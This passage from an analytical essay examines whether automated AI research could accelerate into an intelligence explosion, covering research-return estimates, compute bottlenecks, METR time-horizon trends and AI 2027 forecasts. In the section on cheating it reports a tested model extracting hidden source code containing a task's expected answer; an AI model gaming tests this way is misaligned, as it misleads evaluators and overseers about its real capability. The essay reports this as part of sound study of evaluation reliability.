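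One of two ways around this is that the growth after the hyperbola ends may still be fast enough. With a three-month floor, speed reaches 1,000 times its starting level at month 63, only 15 months later than in the model without a floor. With a 12-month floor, the same increase takes 11 years.

The improvements could also get larger with each turn. Suppose each turn takes three months and the feedback is as strong as in Roodman's imaginary economy, so that A goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806. After five turns, or 15 months, A has passed three million. Ord's theorem rules out an infinity here, but that makes little practical difference, because the growth would probably hit a ceiling within another turn or two.

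Ord's result therefore weakens predictions of a definite date more than predictions of very rapid change. In an interview Wiblin (2026) recorded in July, Ord said AI that improves AI probably won't cause an explosion, but he found the possibility credible. He thinks much depends on whether progress comes mainly from many small adjustments, which present systems may be able to find, or from rare new ideas, which they haven't yet shown they can produce. The mathematics of the loop can't settle that because it takes the size of each improvement as given.

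## AI systems that do AI research

Whether AI research speeds itself up depends on how much each improvement helps to produce the next one. Charles Jones, the economist who traces steady growth to a growing population, published an equation for this in 1995. He wrote it for human researchers, but several recent papers substitute AI systems for them. One ratio then determines whether growth accelerates, and researchers can try to measure it.

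### Jones's research equation

The equation is:

dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, L is research labour, and δ is a constant. For AI, A usually means software efficiency, or how much work an AI system can do with a given amount of computing power.

The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help. With λ at 0.8, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only 1.74 times as fast, because they sometimes duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With β at 0.6, each time A doubles, its percentage growth rate falls by about a third if the number of researchers stays the same.

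A fixed number of human researchers would therefore improve a technology more and more slowly. AI researchers are different because better software adds to their number. As Ord sets out, their labour is the computing power they run on, C, multiplied by the efficiency of the software, so L = C·A. Putting this into Jones's equation gives:

dA/dt = δ·C^λ·A^(1+λ−β)

If C stays constant, this is the growth equation from the first section with B = λ − β. Growth is superexponential when λ is larger than β, that is, when the returns to research, r = λ/β, are above 1.

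If λ = 0.8 and β = 0.6, r is about 1.33. When efficiency doubles, the AI workforce doubles too, which raises the pace of research by 74%. But new ideas also become harder to find, which cuts that higher pace by about a third and leaves the growth rate 15% above its old level. The next doubling then takes 0.87 times as long as the last. If λ = 0.6 and β = 0.8 instead, r is 0.75 and each doubling takes 1.15 times as long as the last.

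These ratios are close to 1, but they compound. If the first doubling takes six months, ten doublings (a thousandfold improvement) take about 3 years in the first case and 10 years in the second.

Knowing r isn't enough to say how fast growth accelerates. An r of 1.33 could also come from λ = 0.4 and β = 0.3. B is then only 0.1, and each doubling takes 0.93 times as long as the last. (Ord uses the letter r for the exponent 1+λ−β. His r and the one here are above 1 in exactly the same cases.)

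Ord points out that this model describes an "efficiency explosion" more than an intelligence explosion, because the AI researchers become more numerous but not smarter. He regards the model as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

### Estimates of r

In the long run, technology can grow steadily only if extra research exactly offsets the growing difficulty of finding ideas. This means λ times the growth rate of research must equal β times the growth rate of technology. Dividing a technology's growth rate by the growth rate of the research put into it therefore gives an estimate of r, which is λ/β.

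In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues measured research effort and the progress it produced in several industries. Their best-known example is Moore's law, which says that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Maintaining that pace in 2014 took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They found similar declines in research productivity in agriculture and medicine.

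The chip figures in this paper imply a high r, although sceptics often cite it against an intelligence explosion. Research effort doubled about four times over that period, while the number of transistors doubled about 21 times. Each doubling of research therefore produced roughly five doublings of the technology, so r was around 5, even though ideas got much harder to find. Chip progress didn't become explosive, because people did most of the research and better chips didn't increase the number of people.

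Estimates for software are lower. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) collects several from the research institute Epoch AI and from Davidson's analyses with Thomas Houlden and Daniel Eth. Chan and colleagues report separate estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill for three fields of AI research.

| What the estimate covers | r | Range |
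| --- | --- | --- |
| Chess programs | 0.8 | |
| Linear programming, a method for allocating resources | 1.1 | |
| Training image-recognition systems | 1.4 | |
| Problem-solving programs | 3.5 | |
| AI software overall (Davidson and Houlden) | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| AI software overall (Eth and Davidson) | | 0.5 to 2 |
| Three fields of AI research (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.2 to 1.9 | |

The first four rows measure only how much less computing a program needs for the same result. Davidson and Houlden adjusted such figures upwards because software research also produces new abilities, and downwards because researchers have limited computing power for experiments.

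The range of estimates for r is extremely wide. With λ at 0.8, an r of 0.4 makes each doubling take 2.3 times as long as the last, so progress soon fades. An r of 3.6 makes each doubling take two-thirds as long as the last, so progress speeds up. The middle of the range is slightly above 1, but the data are compatible with either outcome.

All of these estimates also rely on data from a period when AI companies were rapidly adding both researchers and computing power, so it is hard to know which of the two caused the progress. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, count both as research effort. They take efficiency to have tripled each year, and people and computing for experiments to have roughly tripled as well, which gives an r of 1. Counting only staff, and assuming that staff doubled each year, would give 1.6. But the higher figure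 may include progress made possible by growth in computing power, and computing power stays constant in a software-only explosion.

Chan and colleagues calculate from Ho and Whitfill's estimates that if AI systems did all of the research and nothing else slowed them down, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about 1.5 years. A year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. This is quick even for an r above 1. In the example with λ = 0.8 and β = 0.6, the pace takes about 4.6 years to rise tenfold if efficiency triples in the first year. Getting there in 1.5 years requires stronger feedback, a faster start or more computing power.

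### Are the growth assumptions justified?

The philosopher David Thorstad argued in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that the case for an intelligence explosion rests on growth assumptions with too little support. He mainly criticized the arguments of philosophers David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom, who had defended the idea at length. Thorstad thought a claim this dramatic needed strong evidence, and that falling research productivity was a reason to expect the opposite.

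Falling productivity is already included in Jones's equation as β, so it is a weaker objection than it first appears. The outcome depends on whether β is larger than λ, and for chips it was much smaller. But Thorstad is right that an explosion isn't guaranteed once machines can design machines. Cunningham and colleagues make the same criticism of I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that there would then "unquestionably" be one. If r were 0.75, progress would slow down even if AI systems did all of the research.

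Thorstad's demand for evidence also applies to the newer estimates. The computing needed to train a language model to the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, which is between nine and ten doublings of efficiency. Someone who expects another thousandfold improvement is assuming that r will stay above 1 for about ten more doublings, with AI systems doing the research instead of people. Von Foerster's team similarly predicted more doublings of population than they had observed.

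### Software, chips and money

AI systems could improve more than software. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network of research sectors in which progress in one makes research in the others more productive. For example, better chips let a company run more AI researchers, who can improve both software and chips.

A simplified version with two sectors shows how such loops combine. Suppose 1% more research labour eventually makes software r_software percent better and chips r_chips percent better. With a fixed budget, AI research labour then rises by r_software + r_chips percent. If that sum is above 1, each increase in labour leads to a larger percentage increase, and growth accelerates.

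If AI systems do only a fraction f of chip research, only that fraction of the work gains from the extra labour. With software research fully automated, the condition becomes:

r_software + f × r_chips > 1

Automating a small share of research outside software can therefore be enough to make growth accelerate. Suppose r is 0.9 for software and 4 for chips. Software can't sustain the acceleration alone, but automating 5% of chip research adds 0.2, which brings the total to 1.1. If r for software is 0.5 instead, the same 5% brings the total to only 0.7, and growth accelerates only if AI systems do more than 12.5% of chip research.

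The full model can handle any number of sectors. Cunningham and colleagues restate it as a matrix of how strongly each input raises the growth of every other input. Growth accelerates if the matrix's dominant eigenvalue, which measures the combined strength of all the feedback loops, is above 1.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues also include an economic loop, in which AI raises output and the extra output pays for more research. This could mean a whole economy investing more in computers, or one AI company spending its growing revenue on them.

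They then ran a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress. In it, automating all software research and 5% of research in other sectors produced a singularity within six years.

This simulation assumes that software research is fully automated, so the six years are not a forecast from today. The result also depends heavily on the automation being complete. In the simplified version, a software r of 1.2 is enough if AI systems do all the work. If they do 80% of it and people do the rest at an unchanging pace, the effective r is 0.96, which is too low without help from chips.

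Davidson, Halperin and colleagues find that such bottlenecks don't overturn their result if AI systems take over the remaining tasks fast enough. This finding is useful, but it depends on the speed of automation, which is also unknown. Chan and colleagues note that nobody has data on which research tasks will stay hard to automate or how much they would slow progress.

For the singularity to occur on the predicted date, the feedback must also stay equally strong at every level of technology, and the generation time must shrink towards zero.

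The economic loop has the least evidence behind it. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of over 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. The loop within AI companies looks stronger, since their revenue has roughly tripled each year. However, outside investors still fund most of these companies' spending, and that funding depends on what investors expect AI to do later.

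### Forethought's odds for three loops

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill work at Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. They estimated how likely each of three loops is to keep accelerating without the others. All their estimates assume that AI has fully automated the work in question and that people don't deliberately slow it down.

| Loop | Chance that it accelerates alone | Chance together with the loops above it |
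| --- | --- | --- |
| AI improves software | 50% | |
| AI designs better chips | 65% | 75% |
| AI and robots produce more chips | 80% | 90% |

The 50% for software reflects an r close to 1. The estimate for chip design starts from an r of about 5, close to what Bloom's numbers imply. It falls to 3 because human thinking is only part of what goes into chip research, then doubles to 6 because better chips also allow developers to train more capable systems. Allowing for ideas becoming harder to find lowers it to 4, and the limits of current chip technology lower it further.

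Each of these adjustments is a rough guess. But even an r of 2 would be well above the threshold, so the conclusion that the chip loop would accelerate doesn't depend on getting every adjustment right. The limits of current technology are the biggest worry, because we can't tell from past growth in chip performance how close those limits are.

In the third loop, if robots can build everything needed to make chips and more robots, doubling the number of robots doubles the output of both. That gives an r of 1, and any improvement in the robots' design raises it. Scarce raw materials would lower it, though innovation has more than made up for scarcity in the past.

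The chances in the last column are lower than they would be if the loops were independent. With independent loops, the chance that at least one of the three works would be 96.5%. The authors estimate 90% because a single discovery could weaken all three, such as finding that extra intelligence helps research very little.

The table doesn't show how fast each loop runs. The loops most likely to accelerate are also the slowest, because they depend on new chips and factories. Even a loop with a 90% chance of accelerating could therefore take decades to become dramatic.

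### When computers are the bottleneck

AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% of its 2024 research computing for the final training of the models it released. The rest went to experiments and other training runs.

If a company has enough computers for a thousand experiments a week, a million AI researchers can't run more than that. They can choose the experiments more carefully and learn more from each result, but nobody knows how much this would help.

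Whitfill and Cheryl Wu studied how AI companies responded when the relative price of researchers and computing changed. A shortage of either is less of a problem if companies can easily use more of the other instead. The study's findings were inconclusive, but Chan and colleagues infer from them that a software-only explosion is impossible if useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs.

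It is unclear whether experiments must grow like this. They may have to, because some ideas work in small models but fail in large ones. But researchers can already predict some properties of a large model from much smaller ones, and AI systems doing research might look for better prediction methods early on.

A shortage of computing power for training could be a second bottleneck. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that efficiency in the first stage of training improved by a factor of 2.5 a year for frontier models but only 1.5 for small ones. Better algorithms may help mainly when companies also train larger models.

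Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example of this, with A for the quality of algorithms and T for training compute:

capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising A from 100 to 1,000 does nothing, because there isn't enough computing power to use the better algorithms. In such a world, automating software research would bring one jump in capability, followed by a wait for more computers.

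But the bias towards large models may have a less worrying explanation. Companies knew they would soon have more computing power, so they had good reason to look for algorithms that would work well with it. If their computing power stopped growing, they would look for different algorithms, though the historical figures can't show how many of those exist.

### Growth spurts

AI systems may also be much better at some parts of research than others. Suppose two processes each use half of the computing needed to train a model. If AI systems make one of them a thousand times as efficient, the total computing needed falls by only about half. Progress would be rapid at first and then stall, unless the other process also improved.

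Some improvements also have a low upper limit. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of low-level code that runs calculations on a chip. If this code already achieves half the speed the chip allows, it can become at most twice as fast. They expect AI to help most with tasks like this, where a computer can quickly check the result, and less with designing new kinds of models.

Data limits progress in a similar way. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of text on the internet to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. In mathematics and programming, AI systems can partly replace this text by generating their own attempts and learning from the ones that succeed. That is harder in biology, where feedback often comes from slow and expensive experiments.

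An acceleration could therefore be narrow. The loop only requires AI systems to become better at AI research, and they could do this without improving as quickly at anything else. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. It could still spread to other abilities, for example if AI researchers found a way for models to learn from much less data.

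### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues also estimated whether AI research had already become self-sustaining, meaning that progress would keep accelerating even if the number of people and the amount of training compute stopped growing.

They measured AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. They estimate that doubling the efficiency of AI software raises the index by about 4.5 points. Since they put r at 1, research effort must double each time efficiency doubles, or growth will slow down. Each extra point on the index must therefore raise research effort by about 15%.

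To estimate the actual figure, they compared two models from the AI company Anthropic. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well below the 15% needed.

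The fourfold figure is probably too high, because people estimated their own productivity and because faster engineers don't speed up every part of research. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, surveyed technical workers, who reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Even a twofold gain over the same 16 points would be only about 4% per point.

A loop below the threshold can still speed up progress. On these figures, the loop has about 56% of the threshold strength. An outside push that makes software 1% more efficient eventually leads to a further 0.56%, then another 0.32%, and so on, for a total of about 2.3%. Progress could be more than twice as fast as it would be without the loop, but it would still depend on people and computers outside the loop.

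*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes a similar distinction with a "reproduction number", like the one epidemiologists use for how many people each patient infects. If the number is above 1, each improvement leads to larger ones in later generations of AI, and if it is below 1, the effects die out. Progress can be rapid in either case, and the number can pass 1 before anyone sees progress accelerate.

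The finding that the loop is still too weak is less secure than the gap between 9% and 15% suggests. Estimates of how fast efficiency improves range from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 10 a year. If the factor is 10 and everything else stays the same, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, below the upper estimate of 9%. But research effort has probably also grown faster than the authors assumed, which would lower r again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months.

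The 9% is also an average since February 2025, and the authors think the true figure has been rising. If the whole fourfold gain came from the last 8 of the 16 points, each of those points would have added 19%, which is above the threshold. The calculation is therefore decent evidence that the loop wasn't self-sustaining over the whole period, but weak evidence about the most recent models.

### What the laboratories have measured

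Automation is rising very quickly, according to the AI companies' own figures. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems wrote over 80% of the code that Anthropic approved in May 2026, up from a few percent in January 2025. The share of Anthropic's research and development that AI systems completed with only high-level human supervision rose from about 1% early in 2026 to 26% in August. When Anthropic published these ratings, it acknowledged that it had used its own models to make them.

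There is also some evidence that AI systems are getting better at deciding what to do next. Anthropic compared its models' choices with those of human researchers at points in real research projects. The models it released in 2025 made the better choice about half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. But OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

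None of these figures shows that AI as a whole has improved twice as fast as before for any sustained period. Chan and colleagues describe progress over the last few years as rapid but largely steady.

This is roughly what one should expect at the current level of automation. If AI systems do 26% of the work instantly and people do the other 74% at their old pace, research becomes only 1.35 times as fast. It becomes twice as fast at 50% automation, 5 times as fast at 80% and 20 times as fast at 95%. These are upper limits if AI doesn't also help with the rest, because the work still needs computers and some of what AI systems do may be work that nobody would have bothered with before.

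The lack of a large acceleration so far is weak evidence about what would happen at 95% automation. By the same reasoning, the last few percent may be hard to automate even if the automated share rises from 1% to 26% in a few months.

The share of code is even harder to interpret. Lines of code merged per engineer at Anthropic rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, but that doesn't imply a proportional rise in progress, because writing code was only part of researchers' work.

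Chan's co-authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the methods behind current AI. They conclude that a software-driven explosion is possible and that the existing evidence fits a coherent path to one. They accept, citing Cunningham and colleagues, that productivity gains haven't reached the threshold yet, but think newer systems are probably approaching it.

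Senior people at two leading AI companies put their names to this, which is significant. But the agreement between these papers is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the papers mostly use the same equation and the same few datasets, and many of the same people wrote them. Davidson is an author of Forethought's estimates, the network model and the paper with Hinton and Bengio. Halperin worked on both the network model and Cunningham's paper, and Whitfill worked on Cunningham's paper and one of the main estimates of r.

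Forecasters have also predicted different things. In May 2026, Clark gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be able to build its own successor without human help. Multiplying this by Forethought's 50% for the software loop gives about a 30% chance of a self-sustaining acceleration, before allowing for human limits on it. In August 2025, METR asked experts and experienced forecasters whether the growth of effective compute, which combines computing power and software efficiency, would triple by 2029. The experts' median was 20% and the forecasters' was 8%. They answered before most of the automation described above had happened, but they were also predicting an actual speed-up, while Clark was predicting a capability.

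The companies already have, or could collect, the numbers behind much of this disagreement. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how they divide their research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems. The best way to learn whether computing power is the bottleneck would be to give teams random amounts of staff and computing power and compare their results, but this would be expensive. A much cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, with twice as much computing power, and with both. If doubling the researchers alone would hardly help, then millions of AI researchers would help much less than one might expect from their number.

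## The length of tasks that AI systems can complete

Outsiders can't easily observe AI companies' research loops, so forecasters mostly extrapolate from what finished systems can do. One popular measure is METR's time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project has called it the best available benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AI.

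Time horizons have doubled about twice as fast since 2024 as they did over the whole period since 2019. This could be the early part of a curve whose doubling time keeps getting shorter, or a single change from one exponential to a faster one, and the two lead to very different forecasts.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR pays experienced software engineers, machine learning engineers and security specialists to attempt a set of tasks as quickly as they can. For most tasks, the length is the average time of the people who succeeded. An AI system then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

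chance of success = 1 / (1 + (L / H)^k)

L is the length of the task, and k measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When L equals H, the chance of success is one half, so H is the 50% time horizon. If k is 1, the 80% time horizon is a quarter of H.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and AI systems usually finish these tasks several times faster. A system with that horizon can consistently succeed at some two-hour tasks and consistently fail at others, rather than having an even chance at each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

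In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the test from 170 to 228 tasks and measured 14 models again. The table shows some of the results, in minutes.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 | 1.6 to 6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 | 32 to 106 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 | 74 to 201 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 | 117 to 480 |
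| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 | 170 to 729 |

The interval for Claude Opus 4.5 runs from under 3 hours to over 12. In March, METR (2026) also corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

Newer models are close to the limit of what the test can measure. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. When METR added Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

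### Doubling times since 2019

The doubling time depends on where the series starts. From 2019 onwards, METR gets 196 days. Starting in 2023 gives 131 days, and starting in 2024 gives 89. In May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute put the doubling time of METR's 80% horizon at 4.2 months, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

Doubling times measured from later starting dates would be shorter if the growth rate had risen steadily, or if it had risen only once, in 2024. A single rise would have this effect because a later start leaves out more of the slow period.

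Growth from one model to the next looks more like a bend than a smooth superexponential curve. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had a horizon of 5 minutes on the newer tasks, so the horizon had less than doubled in the 14 months since GPT-4. It then grew twelvefold in nine months, to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one hour, doubling every 2.6 months. From there to Claude Opus 4.5, it doubled every 3.7 months, whereas on a smooth superexponential curve the last doublings should have been the shortest. The intervals are wide, though, so this comparison is only weak evidence.

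The choice of tasks may have exaggerated the leap in the middle. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of task length. Difficulty hardly changed for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4o's horizon was within this range and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was beyond it, so the 89-day figure probably overstates the pace. But growth after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all of it beyond this range, was still much faster than the average since 2019.

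METR found that an exponential fitted the data on models released up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola did. This test predates most of the fast period, so it can't show which curve better fits the growth since then.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, the combined test score from the previous section, gives clearer evidence of a bend in the trend. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI found that the best score rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. The pace has changed little since then. The best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year.

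The two measures agree quite well. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam reports a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. At 15 points a year, the horizon doubles every four months.

### AI 2027's shrinking doublings

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research within a few years. The timelines forecast behind it considered several possible trends in time horizons, and gave a little under half of the probability to a superexponential one. In that version, each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes four months, the next ones take 3.6, 3.24 and 2.92 months, and all of them together take:

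4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months

This is hyperbolic growth with a B of only about 0.15, compared with about 1 for the 1960 population curve. It still reaches infinity in little more than three years because it starts so fast. The table shows how many times longer the horizon gets, with and without shrinking doubling times.

| Months from the start | Every doubling takes 4 months | Each doubling is 10% shorter |
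| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | 8 | 10 |
| 18 | 23 | 51 |
| 24 | 64 | 415 |
| 30 | 181 | 9,100 |
| 36 | 512 | 3.8 million |
| 40 | 1,024 | infinite |

In June 2025, a physicist who writes as titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. One objection was that the superexponential formula gives almost the same date whatever AI systems can do today. In the example above, a system that starts with a one-hour horizon reaches a month of working time (about 167 hours) after 22 months. A system that starts at one second gets there after 35 months, and one that starts at a billionth of a second gets there after just under 40 months. The forecast therefore depends mostly on the assumption that doubling times shrink, and titotal thought neither the data nor the theory behind that assumption was good enough. titotal also pointed out that a graph the team had shared didn't show the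 curve in its model.

Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the forecast, accepted several of the criticisms and made corrections, but he still thought superexponential growth was plausible. This is reasonable, because the objection about starting points is very damaging to a formula that applies at every task length, from a nanosecond to a year, but much less damaging to the claim that doublings become easier once systems can handle tasks of several hours.

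The project's next model, from December 2025, related time horizons to the computing power and research behind AI systems, not only to the date. It put the full automation of coding a few years later than the earlier 2025 forecast. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* put the current doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months.

The 2025 curve has been more accurate than some critics expected. In *tdko's Shortform*, tdo (2025) posted that GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. A commenter called this strong evidence against the superexponential line in *AI 2027*, which reached four hours at the end of 2025. But Naam gives an 80% horizon of four hours for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026, only a few months later than the line predicted. If the horizon had doubled every four months from GPT-5, it would have reached four hours in about September 2026. Some of the difference comes from METR's new tasks, which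 raised GPT-5's 50% horizon by 55%. One model ahead of an exponential trend is also weak evidence for superexponential growth, because the next model may fall back to the trend.

### Why long tasks might become easier

The main argument for acceleration is that long tasks need general skills, such as planning, keeping track of progress, and noticing and fixing mistakes. Someone who can carry out a one-month project already has most of the skills for a two-month project, while going from one-minute to two-minute tasks might require learning more. If AI systems acquire these general skills, each further doubling of task length should take less improvement than the last.

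People can also work on projects of almost any length. The AI 2027 forecasters argued that an AI system with all of a person's skills should therefore have an extremely long horizon. If such a system arrives by some date, the curve must steepen before then. This argument is plausible, but it assumes that such a system is coming soon, and forecasters use the time horizon partly to find out whether that is true.

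Ordinary progress could also produce an accelerating time horizon. Suppose a system has the same chance of making a mistake that ruins the task in every hour of work, and engineers lower that chance by two percentage points each year.

| Year | Chance of a fatal mistake per hour | 50% horizon | Growth over the year before |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 8% | 9 hours | |
| 1 | 6% | 12 hours | 33% |
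| 2 | 4% | 17 hours | 50% |
| 3 | 2% | 35 hours | 100% |
| 4 | 0% | infinite | infinite |

As the error rate falls linearly to zero, the time horizon grows hyperbolically and becomes infinite in year 4. This is possible because an infinite time horizon only means that the system no longer makes fatal mistakes on this kind of task.

Ord compares this to the early mathematics of black holes. The equations had a singularity at the edge of the black hole, and physicists took decades to establish that it came only from their choice of coordinates. Similarly, the mean time between a machine's failures can go to infinity on the day its reliability reaches 100%. Ord's earlier point about logarithms, that a singularity on one scale is also a singularity on the other, doesn't apply here because a percentage can't rise above 100.

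An infinite METR horizon would therefore mean only that a system was perfectly reliable on the kinds of task in the test, however long they were. The system might still be bad at learning on the job, learning from few examples or having original ideas. Another system might solve much harder problems with less computing power. Ord also notes that a time horizon measures duration, not speed, so a longer horizon doesn't necessarily shorten the next cycle of the research loop.

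The assumption of a constant error rate is questionable. GPT-5 failed every attempt at about a third of the tasks near its horizon, whereas random failures would have been spread across nearly all of them. This suggests that it lacked particular skills. If so, progress depends on which skills the next systems acquire, and they may not acquire them at a steady or accelerating pace.

In *General capability*, Gregory Lewis (2026) argues that no measure of AI capability has a unit that always represents the same amount, as a degree Celsius does for temperature. He thinks that without such a unit, we can't know whether AI capability is improving exponentially or stalling. This is a good reason not to treat time horizons or index points as amounts of intelligence. But hours of work are a meaningful unit for some purposes, and someone deciding what to delegate to an AI system can still care whether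 the time horizon is accelerating.

### Few long tasks, and some cheating

The evidence is thinnest for the longest tasks, where superexponential growth would differ most from a one-time switch to faster exponential growth. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more. METR measured human times for only five of those, and the other lengths are estimates.

ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (29 November 2026), tested how much uncertainty about how long the tasks take people matters. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that doubles the length of every task also doubles every model's horizon, without affecting how fast horizons grow.

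However, METR may have assigned more skilled people to the harder tasks, and ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check. If METR did, the recorded times for long tasks are too short, and horizons have grown faster than the chart shows.

Cheating has also made the newest measurements hard to interpret. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested in the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model's measured horizon depends heavily on how METR detects and treats such attempts. A trend across several models could therefore change slope because the models cheat more, or because METR gets better at catching them.

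METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear instructions and results that a computer can score. The people who set the human times had little background knowledge of each project, so METR compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire or a freelancer. An expert who already knows the project may finish it much sooner.

### Research tasks inside the companies

AI companies have begun to publish AI agents' success rates on the companies' own research tasks. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported how often agents completed these tasks without help.

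| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These are large gains in seven months, but they start from a much lower level than METR's chart suggests. Naam calculates that the 80% horizon is about 16 minutes for real research tasks at OpenAI, even after an upward adjustment for unclear instructions and faulty tools, and about 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on Epoch's index and METR's tasks are 33 and 41 times as long. He concludes that the influential charts are inaccurate for real work, and that the gap is growing.

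How quickly the time horizon grows depends partly on the success rate one chooses. If we fit the kind of curve METR uses to OpenAI's four figures, the 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes in March to 2 hours 13 minutes in October, doubling every five months, while the 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. This is a rough calculation, and the 80% values lie far below the task lengths in the table.

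This happens because success fell off less sharply with length in October than in March. OpenAI's breakdown suggests why length isn't very informative for this work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. If some short tasks require skills that the agents lack, the 80% horizon will stay low until they acquire them. On METR's own tasks, the 50% and 80% horizons have followed similar trends, so Naam is right that the benchmark can't replace data from real work.

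A large gap in level wouldn't by itself cause a long delay. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 20 months at four months each. Slower growth in horizons on real work would matter much more if it continued, but the available data cover too short a period to tell whether it will.

### METR's results since September

In September 2026, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, chosen mainly to show how the model might affect AI research. On 5 November, it published a broader study of Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic's internal version of the capabilities index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as from March 2024 until then. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the confidence interval as 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI's help with research.

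This would be a second acceleration after the one in 2024, which makes a continuing curve more plausible. If each doubling had taken 10% less time than the last, starting from four months in March 2024, progress in the year from October 2025 would have been about 2.1 times as fast as in the previous 19 months, which is close to METR's figure. But the same curve would require eight doublings in that year. Anthropic's index was rising by about 29 points a year, which is fewer than six doublings if the rule of thumb of five points per doubling applies to this index too. Two separate increases in the growth rate would fit the speed-up just as well as a continuing curve, and there is little data to support either explanation.

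Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says the public models alone could support the view that there was one jump, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise no change in pace, but that Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out. On a forum, dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, found that a jump with Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also fits well. In that case, the lasting acceleration would be smaller than a factor of 1.9. Naam adds that some of Anthropic's rapid progress came from catching up with its competitors, which would help explain why Epoch's index for the whole industry has risen so steadily.

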